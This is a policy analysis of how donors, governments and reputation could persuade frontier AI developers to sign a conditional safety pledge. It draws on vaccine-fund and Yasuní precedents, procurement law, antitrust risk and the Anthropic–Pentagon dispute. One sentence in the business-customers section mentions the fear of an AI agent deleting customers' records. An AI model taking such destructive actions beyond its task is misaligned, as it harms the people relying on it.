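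The donors kept their word. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, reported in its *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* that they had paid in $1.47 billion by the end of 2019, of which $1.238 billion had gone toward vaccines. The drug companies did not have to trust each donor, because the World Bank had promised to transfer the money on schedule even if a donor defaulted. Canada, Norway and the United Kingdom paid only when the bank asked them to, so their share worked much like a guarantee.

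By then 60 of the 73 eligible countries had introduced the vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. Nobody knows how many of those lives the fund saved, because the companies might have supplied some of the vaccine anyway. As a rough test, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi supported over a similar period without such a fund. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poor countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had grown as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

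*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), is more critical. MSF pointed out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, so the fund did little to speed up research. Pfizer and GSK received 82 percent of the money but expanded production too cautiously, which left countries short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. An Indian manufacturer with a much cheaper vaccine did not win a contract until 2020. Two days later, the donors moved the remaining money to a fund for COVID-19 vaccines, according to Usher's *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (2020).

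The $3.50 price was probably higher than necessary, since both companies kept supplying the vaccine after it fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues defended the higher price, arguing that offering too little would have been a far worse mistake than offering too much. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. The same reasoning supports a generous refund bonus, as long as it stays below the level at which developers would profit by colluding.

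Ecuador had much less success raising money for restraint. In 2007 it offered to leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if the rest of the world paid it $3.6 billion, half the income it would give up. By August 2013 donors had committed $52.2 million and deposited only $10.2 million, according to *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013), a digest from the UN Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Italy had promised $44.1 million and deposited $3.9 million. President Rafael Correa then canceled the plan and opened the area to drilling.

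The Yasuní fund had a threshold, like an assurance contract. Ecuador could end the plan if the fund did not receive $100 million by the end of 2011, and had guaranteed to refund the donors in that case. Ecuador announced that it had passed the threshold with $116 million, but this figure included $47 million of German aid that would never go through the fund, and most of the rest was only promised. If only deposits had counted, the fund would have fallen far short, and the donors could have had their money back two years earlier. This is a good reason to count only binding signatures toward the threshold of a safety pledge.

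Some donors doubted that Correa was sincere, because Ecuador was expanding drilling elsewhere in the Amazon. Gudrun Kopp, a senior official in Germany's development ministry, worried that paying into the fund "would set a precedent that could ultimately prove very costly". A government that paid AI developers to slow down could expect similar requests from other industries. Refund bonuses would set a less expensive precedent than success payments.

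The table compares these funds with the sums a safety pledge might need.

| Promise | Amount | Money paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccines | $1.5 billion promised | $1.47 billion by the end of 2019 |
| Leaving oil under Yasuní | $3.6 billion sought | $10.2 million by August 2013 |
| Refund bonuses for a pledge that five developers want | $4 billion to $8 billion | Untried |
| Success payments for a pledge that five developers would lose from | About $105 billion | Untried |

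An $8 billion bonus fund would be about five times as large as the vaccine fund. Ten governments could finance it by giving $800 million each, not much more than the $635 million that Italy alone gave for vaccines. Legislatures seem unlikely to approve success payments of $105 billion, which would be 70 times the vaccine fund and would go mostly to some of the richest companies in the world.

The vaccine fund paid for success, so it is a closer precedent for success payments than for refund bonuses. But it shows that companies will act on a conditional public promise when a reliable institution backs it. The World Bank or a similar body could back refund bonuses too, although the bonuses might have to be paid within weeks, while the vaccine donors had years to pay.

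### Why pay developers if a law could bind them?

A government that can afford to pay developers may also be able to order them to comply. A law binds companies that would have refused to sign, and the government pays no bonuses. If developers would lose from the pledge, a law also lets the government avoid success payments.

Payment has an advantage when the developer is in another country. Italy, Canada and Norway could help pay for a Pfizer vaccine factory, though they had no power to order the company to build one. Countries without their own frontier AI developers are in a similar position with American companies. They can regulate what those companies sell to their citizens but have little power over when a model starts training in Texas. American law cannot directly bind DeepSeek or Alibaba either, but the US could in principle offer them a bonus. Few American politicians would want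 to defend a payment to a Chinese AI company, though, even if it was unlikely to have to be paid.

Payment is less useful as a way around a deadlocked legislature. US agencies cannot promise money that Congress has not provided, so a Congress that could not agree on a law would still have to agree to fund the payments. Congress might approve an unpopular payment more readily than a restraint on the whole industry, but there is little reason to count on that. Foreign governments could contribute without waiting for Congress.

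A credible threat of legislation could replace most of the money. In the earlier example of an unpopular pledge, each developer loses $20 billion by complying and $1 billion by signing. The threatened law has to be harsher than the pledge. If it imposed only the same restraint, a developer that refused to sign would lose at most $20 billion and still save the $1 billion. But if the pledge's failure brought a 50 percent chance of a law that would leave each developer $50 billion worse off, refusing would cost the last developer $25 billion on average, so it would rather sign and lose $21 billion.

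The government would still need a refund bonus of just over $1 billion per developer, but not the $105 billion in success payments. This works only if developers believe the legislature would act, and they will doubt it if the legislature has already failed to pass a milder law.

### Turning contracts into a refund bonus

Governments could instead favor signers when buying AI services, which might not require new spending. To work as a refund bonus, the preference has to apply even if the pledge fails. If it began only when the pledge took effect, it would be a success payment. It also has to exclude developers that refused to sign, because otherwise it would give nobody a reason to sign.

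The US government is buying much more AI than it did two years ago, but little of the money can be traced to frontier models. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counted $7.2 billion in committed spending on AI contracts in 2026, which would rise to $91.8 billion if agencies used the contracts in full. These totals cover every kind of AI, including consulting and technical services. The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value, according to IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*.

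The best-known contracts with frontier developers are far smaller. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). At the rate Anthropic was earning at the end of October 2026, $200 million was less than one day's revenue. Anthropic had expected more than $500 million of annual revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, an automated summary of its court filings. That is about 0.6 percent of its recent revenue. Searches found no comparable total for America's allies.

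The assumptions in this example favor procurement. Each of five developers sells $500 million a year to governments and keeps 40 percent as profit. The pledge takes effect only if all five sign. For four years, governments buy only from signers and divide the full $2.5 billion a year equally among them. If nobody signs, governments keep buying from all five. The table shows how much more a developer sells to governments if it signs than if it refuses, and the present value of the extra profit at a 10 percent discount rate.

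| How many of the other four sign | Extra sales per year from signing | Present value of the extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| One | $1.25 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Two | $833 million | $1.1 billion |
| Three | $625 million | $0.8 billion |
| All four | $500 million | $0.6 billion |

This extra profit has the same effect on the condition for signing as a refund bonus. For a pledge that every developer wants, it makes signing the dominant strategy if signing costs less than about $0.8 billion. The earlier estimate of that cost ran from $20 million to $2 billion, so the preference alone would be enough for some developers, and a cash bonus could make up the difference for the others.

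Unlike a refund bonus, the preference also influences the last developer to sign, because that developer would lose its government sales by refusing. But $0.6 billion is far less than the $21 billion the developer would lose from an unpopular pledge. The preference would outweigh that loss only if each developer had about $17 billion a year of government sales at stake, or $83 billion for all five. That total is more than 11 times what the US government committed to all AI in 2026.

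The preference would be stronger if it also covered government contractors. In court filings of March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that losing its defense work put hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's revenue at risk, and that the total loss could reach "multiple billions" if other customers also pulled back (The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). If $3 billion of revenue a year were at stake for four years, the profit on it would be worth about $3.8 billion, nearly twice the highest estimate of the cost of signing. But thousands of contractors would have to stop using the models of a company that refused to sign for government work, however good those models were.

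Excluding developers that refuse the pledge could also deny governments the best model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called its earlier reliance on a single model a mistake because the leading model can change every month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If only one developer signed, a strict preference for signers would recreate that reliance.

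### How the Pentagon used its contracts

The Pentagon has already used its buying power to pressure a frontier developer, but it wanted fewer restrictions on how models are used. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". When the talks broke down in early 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars defense contractors from using Claude models in their work for the Pentagon.

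The dispute soon affected Anthropic's other business. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that the defense secretary's announcement, taken literally, would have forced a chip supplier to stop selling to Anthropic. According to AllMind AI, one customer paused a $15 million deal, and two financial firms refused to complete deals worth $80 million without the right to cancel.

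In late August the Pentagon added OpenAI's and xAI's models to an internal AI portal that already had Google's (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Michael.

The designation rests on two separate laws, and courts have ruled differently on each version. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude a national-security risk.

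Anthropic went to court rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, and its total revenue kept growing quickly. This suggests that government contracts alone cannot make a large developer abandon a policy it cares about. They might still persuade a developer that is already close to signing a pledge.

The dispute also gives developers a reason to fear signing. A military that wants the newest models may dislike a pledge to delay them, just as it disliked Anthropic's limits on their use. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that contract documents show the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Losing $500 million of government sales a year for four years would add about $0.6 billion to a developer's cost of signing. Civilian agencies might be friendlier to a pledge, but they account for only about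 1 percent of the potential value of federal AI contracts.

### What procurement law allows

US law generally requires agencies to let all qualified suppliers compete, so an agency could not simply limit its purchases to signers. It could more easily ask every bidder for something related to the product, such as an outside audit of the model. The General Services Administration, which negotiates standard contracts for federal agencies, has drafted a clause on data rights and safeguards for AI products. But the clause was not among the changes the agency announced for June 2026, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

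A president has some power to go further. In 1978 Jimmy Carter ordered agencies to withhold large contracts from companies that ignored voluntary limits on wages and prices. An appeals court allowed this the following year, in *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, because lower inflation would reduce what the government paid for its purchases. The case is a close precedent for favoring signers, since the limits were voluntary but companies that refused them lost business. But when Joe Biden later used the same procurement law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts kept the order blocked.

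A president who wanted to favor signers would therefore have to explain how the pledge made government purchasing cheaper or better. That is easier if the pledge requires audits than if it requires a pause in training, which would delay the products the government wants to buy. Congress could authorize a broader preference, but that would again depend on a legislature that may be blocked. European Union law similarly requires the criteria for choosing a supplier to relate to the subject of the contract.

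Developers might also doubt that the preference would last. US agencies can usually cancel a contract when it suits the government, and a new administration could drop the preference. Cash in escrow is more dependable, so procurement works better as a supplement to a refund bonus than as a replacement.

### Why a joint pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argued in June 2026 that a joint pause might fall into this group, because competitors would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

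Courts might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress. Felstead thought judges might be more lenient with AI developers, given how catastrophic the risk is, but doubted that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

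The antitrust risk depends on how the developers coordinate. If each one decides for itself to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal agreement is much riskier. Felstead thought it would be more defensible for each developer to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor that can order pauses, although one company's failed test would still restrict the others.

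An assurance contract for a pause is close to the riskiest version under antitrust law. Even if each developer signed separately with a trustee, its promise would take effect only if its rivals made the same promise. The contract would state what each company must stop doing, who checks and what happens to a company that cheats. As Felstead pointed out, the terms that make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

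A pledge on outside audits is much safer, because developers can accept auditors without limiting what they sell. The risk grows if the pledge lets auditors delay a release.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Developers have already faced a lawsuit over a slowdown, even though they had signed nothing. On September 18, six days after Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, reducing the value of their subscriptions (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

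The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down independently. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their complaint is about agreements between rivals, and they cite the July statement by employees as an early sign of coordination. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. Even so, US law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, and the statement was a request for government help.

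The executives' general statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and a court could reasonably find that the four had only expressed similar opinions. A signed pledge would remove that defense. The lawsuit is therefore little help in judging whether a pledge is legal, but it makes it very likely that someone would sue over one.

### What antitrust law adds to the price of a pledge

The legal risk affects both the cost of signing and the cost of complying. If the pledge fails, nobody slows down and customers lose nothing, so a lawsuit would mainly cost the developers legal fees and management time. Even if these came to $50 million per developer, they would be well within the earlier estimate of the cost of signing, and a refund bonus could cover them.

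If the pledge takes effect, the developers may owe damages, which US antitrust law triples. Suppose each of five developers sells $80 billion a year, about what Anthropic was earning by the end of October, and a court decides that a six-month pause made their products worth 5 percent less to customers. Each developer's damages would be $2 billion, tripled to $6 billion, for a total of $30 billion across the five. The plaintiffs could collect all $30 billion from any one of them.

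In the earlier example of a pledge that every developer wants, each gains $9 billion after all costs. A 20 percent chance of paying $6 billion reduces that to $7.8 billion, so signing is still worthwhile on average. But if the court put the harm at 10 percent and the developers were sure to lose, each would owe $12 billion and end up $3 billion worse off. Legal risk alone would then create a need for success payments totaling more than $15 billion.

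A larger refund bonus would not solve this problem, because a developer receives the bonus only if the pledge fails and owes these damages only if the pledge succeeds. Courts also generally will not enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law, so developers could not hold one another to the pledge and might not even be able to sue for an unpaid bonus.

### Who could remove the legal risk

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated, or at least enabled, discussions between developers. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work does not need to wait for a waiver. That is true of steps each company can take alone, but less clearly so of a joint pause.

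An antitrust waiver that covered only talks would do part of what a refund bonus does, because it would reduce what developers stand to lose if the pledge never took effect. To protect them after it took effect, the waiver would also have to cover keeping the pledge.

Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead noted that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines could explain when regulators would weigh the benefits of a pause rather than automatically condemn it.

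Guidance would be quick, but it would not bind customers or state attorneys general, who are the most likely to sue and can bring their own cases. Subscribers filed the September lawsuit, so a favorable letter from the Justice Department would not have prevented it. Guidance, the experts' preferred solution, would probably be enough for audits and joint safety research but too weak for a long pause.

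The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection without a new law. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defense against antitrust claims. The first Trump administration used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate on protective equipment. But that agreement was meant to increase supply, and a court might not allow the act to be used to limit production.

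Federal antitrust law does not apply to private companies that follow a clearly stated state policy to limit competition, as long as the state actively supervises them. A state such as California or New York might therefore be able to protect a pledge, but courts read this exception narrowly, and other states could object to one state restraining a national industry.

Felstead thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reached specified capabilities, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He also thought this was the least likely solution in the near term. Such a law would make the assurance contract largely unnecessary.

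### Whether relief would do more than a bonus

Antitrust relief would probably do more for a pledge to pause than a larger refund bonus would. In the example with $12 billion of damages, the pledge would leave each developer $9 billion better off with relief, instead of $3 billion worse off without it. The relief would cost the government almost nothing.

Antitrust relief would remove the legal risk of signing, but it would not make developers trust one another, so they would still need a refund bonus to compensate for the other drawbacks of signing. Relief also would not help with a pledge that developers would dislike even if it were clearly legal. Audits carry little antitrust risk, so a small bonus may be more useful than relief for audit pledges.

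Antitrust relief would leave customers with less protection against real collusion. Developers could use safety meetings to discuss prices, or agree to delay a model that was expensive to run but not dangerous. For this reason, Felstead opposed a general exemption. A narrow waiver could cover one published pledge, expire on a fixed date and leave every agreement about prices or customers open to prosecution.

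### Whether the funder could be sued

A funder that pays competitors to limit their output could be liable even if it sells no AI. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple, though not a publisher itself, had organized an illegal agreement among five book publishers to raise the price of e-books. Apple paid $450 million to settle claims by states and consumers. A charity that drafted a pause agreement and paid rival developers to sign it would have a better motive, but after the engineers' case it could not use that motive as a defense.

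The funder could be liable for far more than the bonuses. In the example with 5 percent harm, plaintiffs could try to recover the full $30 billion from a foundation that had expected to risk no more than $8 billion. They would know that it had the money, because the contract required it to prove this to the developers. The foundation would face this risk only if the pledge took effect, when it would otherwise get all its money back.

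The US government would be a safer funder, because federal antitrust law does not apply to it. Foreign governments usually have immunity in American courts, but not for commercial activities, and a court might treat paying companies to sign a contract as commercial. Neither protection would cover the developers. A private funder should insist that any waiver for a pause name the funder and the trustee as well as the signers, and should not open the pledge for signature until it has that waiver.

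## Whether reputation could replace the money

A developer that signs a safety pledge may find it easier to hire researchers and win customers, and one that refuses may find it harder. If these effects were large enough, nobody would need to pay a refund bonus. By a rough estimate, the effect of signing on a large developer's reputation is worth between −$0.9 billion and $2.8 billion. That might cover a cost of signing near $1 billion, but not a cost of complying in the tens of billions.

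### Credit and blame in the decision to sign

Suppose the trustee publishes every invited developer's decision after the deadline. If the pledge has failed, each signer gains credit worth C, and each developer that refused suffers discredit worth D. Under a unanimity rule, a developer that refuses always ends up with −D, so the earlier condition for signing becomes:

F + C ≥ [e − D − p × (V − S)] / (1 − p)

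Each dollar's worth of credit replaces a dollar of the refund bonus. Discredit for refusing has the same effect as lowering the cost of signing, and it also influences a pivotal signer. When p reaches 1, the developer can no longer expect to collect the refund bonus F or the credit C, but it would still suffer the discredit D if it refused.

In the earlier case of a pledge that costs more than it is worth (V = 30, S = 50 and e = 1, in billions of dollars), a developer that puts p at 90 percent needs a refund bonus of 190. One billion of credit lowers that to 189, while one billion of discredit lowers it to 180. A pivotal signer would need discredit of 21, or a mix of discredit and success payments totaling 21.

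A company that refuses alone probably gets the most blame, because everyone can see that it stopped the pledge. If two companies refuse, each can point out that the pledge would have failed even with its signature. A developer that dislikes a pledge therefore has a reason to look for another developer that will also refuse.

Reputational rewards are less vulnerable to collusion than cash. Five developers can let a pledge fail and share the cash bonuses. But if the signers' reward is customers and staff who leave the company that refused, the group as a whole gains nothing.

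### Researchers

Staff may have more influence than any other audience, because the best researchers are scarce and rivals want them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that pay packages for the very top researchers had reached hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her publication that AI chief executives must prioritize safety to keep such people. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized, and employees say they helped move the company toward working with state lawmakers on regulation. OpenAI gave up much less in these concessions than it would in a pause. It also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi read as a sign that its tolerance for dissent has limits.

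The best figures on where researchers go come from the investment firm SignalFire, as reported by Fortune (2025). Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI, and at Google DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain part of this, but so may the prospect of owning shares in a fast-growing company. DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its recent hires without the same reputation.

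Some researchers leave AI companies over safety. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes several who quit OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation, according to The State of AI. He resigned in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns but kept their jobs. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by late November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

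Anthropic seems to worry that newer recruits care less about its mission. According to Fortune (2026), it asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The threat of resignations weakens as more employees join for the shares.

If ten elite researchers left because their employer refused to sign, and replacing each one cost an extra $100 million, the company would lose $1 billion. If 50 less famous engineers also left, at an extra $2 million each, the loss would rise to $1.1 billion. No pledge has yet caused departures on that scale.

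### The public

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, just after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as they had the day before, one-star reviews rose by 775 percent, and downloads fell by 13 percent, according to Sensor Tower estimates reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*.

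Claude ranked 124th among free apps in the US App Store a month before Sensor Tower (2026) recorded it in first place on February 28. Its US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time that day, according to figures in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). 9to5Mac noted that Claude had already entered the top ten in mid-February after a Super Bowl advertising campaign, so some of the interest was older.

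The dispute did much less visible damage to ChatGPT's position. The app fell only to second place, and OpenAI had recently reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers. Most people who delete a free app were not paying subscribers. If 1 percent of subscribers had canceled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $120 million in revenue over a year. Searches found no figures on how many users stayed away.

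Refusing to sign a safety pledge would probably provoke a weaker reaction, because autonomous weapons and mass surveillance are easier to understand than a conditional agreement about training models. But the dispute also gave angry users an obvious alternative, since Anthropic had just turned down what OpenAI accepted. A published list of signers would give users a similar choice.

### Business customers

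Businesses matter more than consumers to a company like Anthropic. According to PitchBook (2026), businesses provided 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in June, when more than 1,000 of them were paying it over $1 million a year. PitchBook estimated that existing customers were spending 40 percent more than a year earlier.

In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst warned that safety failures could damage business customers' trust, especially as AI agents gain access to real systems. These customers have good reason to fear an agent that deletes their records, but less reason to care whether its developer signed a pledge. Some would dislike a pledge that delayed the next model.

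Searches found no measured case from 2025 or 2026 of business customers leaving a developer because it had weakened a safety promise. The known losses came when some of Anthropic's customers paused or renegotiated deals after the Pentagon punished the company for keeping its restrictions.

### Governments and investors

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It is unclear whether governments would be angrier at a company that signed a pledge or at one that refused. State lawmakers who want a slowdown might blame the company that refused, while the Pentagon might blame the signers. A new state law would bind the signers too, so it would leave the company that refused no worse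 off than its rivals, but a procurement preference for signers could put that company alone at a disadvantage.

Investors have given no clear signal either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on the day it announced its training delay, while the Nasdaq gained 1.45 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). That added roughly $260 billion to the company's value, about ten times the highest estimate of what the delay would cost. But the shares had also risen about 11 percent on the trading day before the announcement. They were recovering from a low of $73.85 the week before, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

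Investors also seemed unmoved by criticism. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, prominent scientists and technology leaders published a statement accusing the company of reckless behavior behind a safety brand (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). It soon had more than 1,000 signers, including Nobel laureates (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). The shares still closed 17 percent above the offering price on their first day, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors may have learned little from the statement, since the company's prospectus had already warned that advanced AI could pose existential risks.

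### What developers lost by weakening their pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that four frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached stated danger limits. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The seven outside experts who grade the companies for its index called the retreat a "moving goalpost".

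Even the experts' grades barely reflected it. Anthropic kept the C+ it had received the previous winter, the highest grade of the nine companies. DeepMind stayed at C and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Meta rose from D to D+, partly because it had published a more detailed safety framework. The grades combine 37 indicators, so a company can make up for a broken promise by doing better on other indicators.

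In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Claude reached the top of the App Store at about the same time. The public was rewarding Anthropic for visibly refusing the Pentagon and apparently paid little attention to the change in policy.

Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between March and its first day of trading in November, and OpenAI's also rose sharply. Neither company has had an obvious loss of customers or staff traceable to the weaker pledges, and searches found no such losses at DeepMind or Meta.

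Anthropic did lose allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Demand for AI was also growing so fast that it could have hidden a modest loss of business. This record therefore does not prove that companies can break promises without losing business, but it does make a loss of several percent of a company's customers look unlikely.

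Part of the explanation may be that all four companies retreated, which left customers without a more faithful developer to switch to. Some of the companies also justified the change by pointing to competitors that had made no such promise. A company could not use that excuse to refuse an assurance contract, which would bind it only if its competitors were bound too. A developer that had said it would pause if others did, and then refused to sign on those terms, would look worse than one that had dropped a unilateral promise to pause.

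### Voluntary programs in other industries

Chemical companies faced a similar loss of public trust after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The American industry's trade association then adopted Responsible Care, a code of conduct on pollution and safety. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members cut their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared similar plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

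*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found a much better result for safety, estimating that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by 69 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, membership helped companies do what was already in their interest, and otherwise mainly improved their image.

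Outside checks seem to help. Companies that adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, must let outside auditors certify them. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) that certified facilities reduced their air pollution more than comparable uncertified ones.

When a developer signs can also matter. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (2010), Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found that early members of a voluntary climate program for American electric utilities reduced their emissions more than late members, many of which seem to have joined for appearances. So if a pledge is already close to its threshold, a late signature is weaker evidence that the developer means to comply.

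These programs had no threshold, and companies could often join without changing much. Signing an assurance contract is riskier, because the developer must comply if enough others sign. The studies are most relevant once a pledge takes effect, when the public should give credit for passing audits rather than for having signed.

### Why the pressure is uneven

Developers already receive some praise for supporting a pause in principle. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind's chief executive had all endorsed the option of pausing without defining what would trigger a pause or who would judge it. If the public cannot tell such statements from a binding pledge, signing one adds little to a developer's reputation.

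The companies' safety frameworks are also so vague that breaking them would bring little blame. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word. An assurance contract can avoid this problem, because outsiders can check whether a company signed by the deadline.

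The pressure is also weakest on some of the companies most likely to refuse. The index's reviewers gave xAI an F and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so few of its employees would resign over a refusal. DeepSeek, which also received an F, has published no safety framework that a refusal would contradict. Staff support for the July petition on pacing was much stronger at Anthropic than at DeepMind. Reputation matters most to developers that have presented themselves as careful, and they probably need the least persuading, whereas a cash bonus is worth the same to every company.

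A funder could increase the pressure by publicizing the result. The Future of Life Institute already grades companies in its index partly on whether they have joined certain voluntary commitments, and it could add a safety pledge. But xAI has been able to sell its models to the Pentagon despite getting an F in that index.

### How much reputation is worth

The estimate depends mostly on how long people remember. By the earlier calculation, Anthropic would lose about $17.5 billion if it permanently lost 1 percent of its business. If it instead lost 1 percent of its sales in the first year and the loss halved every year afterward, the cost would be only about $0.6 billion, assuming annual sales of $81 billion, a 40 percent profit margin and a 10 percent discount rate.

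The table assumes that customer losses fade at this rate. It compares signing with refusing when the pledge fails, in billions of dollars. The developer in the table combines Anthropic's sales to businesses with ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers, so the highest figures are generous.

| Audience | Lowest | Highest | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 0 | 1.1 | At most, a refusal drives away ten elite researchers and 50 other engineers |
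| Consumers | 0 | 0.4 | At most, 5% of subscribers leave after a refusal |
| Business customers | 0 | 1.0 | At most, a refusal costs 2% of business sales |
| Governments | −0.6 | 0 | At worst, a signer loses $500 million of government sales a year for four years |
| Investors | −0.3 | 0.3 | Signing changes the price of a $30 billion share sale by up to 1% |
| Total | −0.9 | 2.8 | |

The percentages are guesses, and they could be too low if refusing to sign did lasting damage. Permanently losing 1.2 percent of its business would cost Anthropic $21 billion, enough to make a pivotal signer accept the unpopular pledge. If the loss halved every year, the company would have to lose more than a third of its sales in the first year to lose as much. It seems safer to assume that the loss would fade, because customers can come back at any time and companies that weakened their pledges have shown no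 sign of permanent losses.

Even the highest total is only about an eighth of that $21 billion. If all of that total came from blame for refusing, the success payments for the unpopular pledge would fall from about $105 billion to about $91 billion. The saving would be useful, but $91 billion is still far more than donors or legislatures are likely to provide.

If every developer wants a pledge and signing it costs $1 billion, reputation could replace the refund bonus entirely, provided the highest estimate of the reputational benefit is right. At the lowest estimate, signing would damage the developer's reputation, and the bonus would have to rise to just over $1.9 billion. A funder that cannot tell which estimate applies to each developer should still offer about $2 billion in cash.
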